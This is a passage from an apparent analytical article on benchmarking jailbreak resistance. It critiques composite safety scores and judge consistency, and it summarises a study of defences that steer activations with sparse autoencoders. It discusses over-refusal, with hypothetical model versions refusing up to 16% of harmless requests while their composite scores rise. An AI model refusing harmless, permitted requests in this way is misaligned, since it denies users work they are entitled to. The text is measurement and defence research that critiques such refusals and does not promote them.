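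Removing a model from the table has similar effects. Llama-3.2-1B has a composite of about 20, but without Qwen2.5-0.5B it would have the highest attack success rate, 65.6%, so that sub-score and the composite would both be zero. Gemma-2-2B is at 65.2%, so a difference of about one reply in 400 would determine which of the two models got the zero.

Rescaling can even reverse a ranking. Suppose attack success in a group of models runs from 0% to 40%, and refusals of harmless requests run from 0% to 10%. Model A has 20% attack success and refuses 2% of harmless requests, while model B has 10% and 6%. Their scores change as follows when someone adds a model that refuses half of all harmless requests:

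| | A's sub-scores | A's geometric mean | B's sub-scores | B's geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 and 80 | 63.2 | 75 and 40 | 54.8 |
| After | 50 and 96 | 69.3 | 75 and 88 | 81.2 |

Nurlanov and colleagues pointed out that changing units doesn't affect how a geometric mean ranks models. But Pal's rescaling also moves the zero point, which changes the ratios between models' scores and can change their ranking.

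Fixing the ends of each scale in advance makes scores comparable over time. Attack success has natural ends at 0% and 100%. With those ends, Phi-3.5-mini would score 74.6 on that component regardless of which other models were in the table.

### Counting the same failures twice

Two of Pal's sub-scores, attack success and uplift, have a correlation of 0.996 because uplift is the attack success rate with jailbreak prompts minus the rate without them, and the rate without them is low for every model. Each sub-score nominally has a quarter of the weight, but attack success effectively gets half. Confused replies also have a correlation of 0.95 with attack success across the twelve models, so the four sub-scores provide much less information than four separate measurements would.

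Uplift causes a further problem because it measures the difference between two failure rates, not how low they are. Phi-3.5-mini complies with 4.8% of plain harmful requests and 25.4% of those inside jailbreak prompts, an uplift of 20.6 points. If a new version refused every plain harmful request and did no better with jailbreak prompts, its uplift would grow to 25.4 points and its composite would fall from 78.1 to 75.6, although it would be safer. The difference between harm categories has the same flaw, since improving the safer category widens it.

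Pal acknowledges the double counting and the dependence on this group of models, and labels the composite "descriptive only". The underlying attack success rates are more useful for tracking. A developer who wants a composite could drop the uplift and replace the difference between categories with the attack success rate in the worst category. An improvement could then never lower the score.

### Four versions of one model

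A composite score can rise while a product becomes more annoying to use. In a hypothetical example, a developer releases four versions of a model and tests each on harmless requests and attacks.

| Version | Harmless requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Attacks resisted | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% | 70% | 84 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 74% | 84 | 82.8 |
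| 3 | 89% | 11% | 79% | 84 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84 | 84.0 |

The harmonic mean rises with every release and the plain average stays the same, while refusals of harmless requests grow eightfold. The harmonic mean rises because the two rates become more equal. Whether trading more of these refusals for better resistance to attacks is an improvement depends on how many requests are attacks and how much harm those attacks do.

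Suppose the model gets a million requests a day and 1% of them are attacks. Between versions 1 and 4, the harmless requests it refuses each day rise from 19,800 to 158,400, and successful attacks fall from 3,000 to 1,600. Version 4 therefore prevents 1,400 successful attacks a day but refuses 138,600 more harmless requests, or 99 for each attack prevented. That ratio may be well worth accepting if the attacks seek help with making a weapon, but far too high if they seek rude jokes.

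Anyone tracking only the composite could also miss the change. If the developer tests each version on 400 harmless requests and 400 attacks, the harmonic mean rises by 2.3 points between versions 1 and 4, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The 14-point increase in refusals has a similar margin of error and is almost certainly not due to chance.

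### The most safety for a given loss

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety and utility as separate measures. It studies a defence that shifts a model's internal activations as it generates text. Two settings control how many features of those activations the defence changes and how strongly. More intervention generally blocks more attacks but does more damage to the model's other abilities.

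Safety is 1 minus the average score from two automatic judges of harmful answers. Utility has three measures: general knowledge, the ability to follow instructions, and fluency. A search then finds the settings that give the most safety without lowering any utility measure by more than a permitted loss, which starts at 5 points. Repeating the search with larger permitted losses gives a curve that shows how much utility is lost for each further gain in safety.

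Limiting each measure separately is stricter than limiting their average. Losses of 0, 0 and 15 points would meet a 5-point limit on the average, but the 15-point loss would break the same limit on a single measure. In the reported results, stronger protection mainly reduced the models' ability to follow instructions, while knowledge often stayed nearly the same, so averaging the three measures would have understated the damage.

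Assogba and colleagues compared their defence with others on four models and 13 types of attack. It gave better trade-offs between safety and utility than the two other adjustable methods that alter activations. Latent adversarial training, which retrains the model against internal disturbances, reached higher peak safety on three of the four models, but each trained model gives only one combination of safety and utility. A single composite score could rank that combination above or below the adjustable defence. The safety-utility curve shows which limits on loss each defence can meet.

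The same approach makes the invented version history easier to judge. Suppose the developer can make version 1's safety filter stricter. The baseline is version 1 as released, and the table shows the best resistance to attacks for each permitted drop in harmless requests answered.

| Permitted loss | Best released version | Version 1 with a stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70% (version 1) | 70% |
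| 5 points | 74% (version 2) | 77% |
| 10 points | 79% (version 3) | 82% |
| 15 points | 84% (version 4) | 86% |

The developer could have done better at every step by keeping version 1 and tightening the filter. The newer versions refuse more, but they are no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Neither the composite nor the two separate rates would have shown this without the extra tests on version 1.

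The baseline has to stay fixed, though. In the example, the share of harmless requests answered falls by at most 5 points with each release, so every release would pass a 5-point limit measured against the previous version, even though the total loss over three releases is 14 points. Version 3 would have failed the same limit measured against version 1.

The method also guards only against losses that it measures. The study's three utility measures don't include over-refusal, and the fluency score comes from replies to harmful requests, where a well-written refusal can score well. If the utility measures leave out answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, all four invented versions might show no loss, and the rule would choose version 4.

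### Keeping the measurement the same

Comparisons between versions also rely on the judge making similar mistakes on each version. Pal had a person recheck about 80 replies per model and measured agreement with the automatic judge on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.91 for the models hardest to attack and 0.71 for the easiest. If a model's safety improves over several versions, the judge may also become more accurate, and part of the measured improvement may come from the judge's greater accuracy.

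How the judge treats confused replies can affect the attack success rate as much as which model is tested. Phi-3.5-mini's rate is 8 points higher than Llama-3.1-70B's. Subtracting all confused replies, as a deliberately harsh check, leaves rates of 16.2% and 15.3%, which are too close to rank the models with only 400 requests. A change in the scoring rule between two versions could therefore look like a change in safety.

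Pal recommends generating replies with the same settings for every model, repeating tests of hosted models at least three times, and recording model names and test dates. The project itself used different settings across models. It sampled words partly at random for some models but always took the most likely word for Phi-3.5-mini, which may account for some of that model's good result.

Old versions may also disappear. Google had retired all its Gemini 1.5 models by September 2025, so nobody can run a new attack on them through the same service. A developer who keeps every reply can rescore them with a better judge, but needs to keep the old models as well to compare versions under a new attack.
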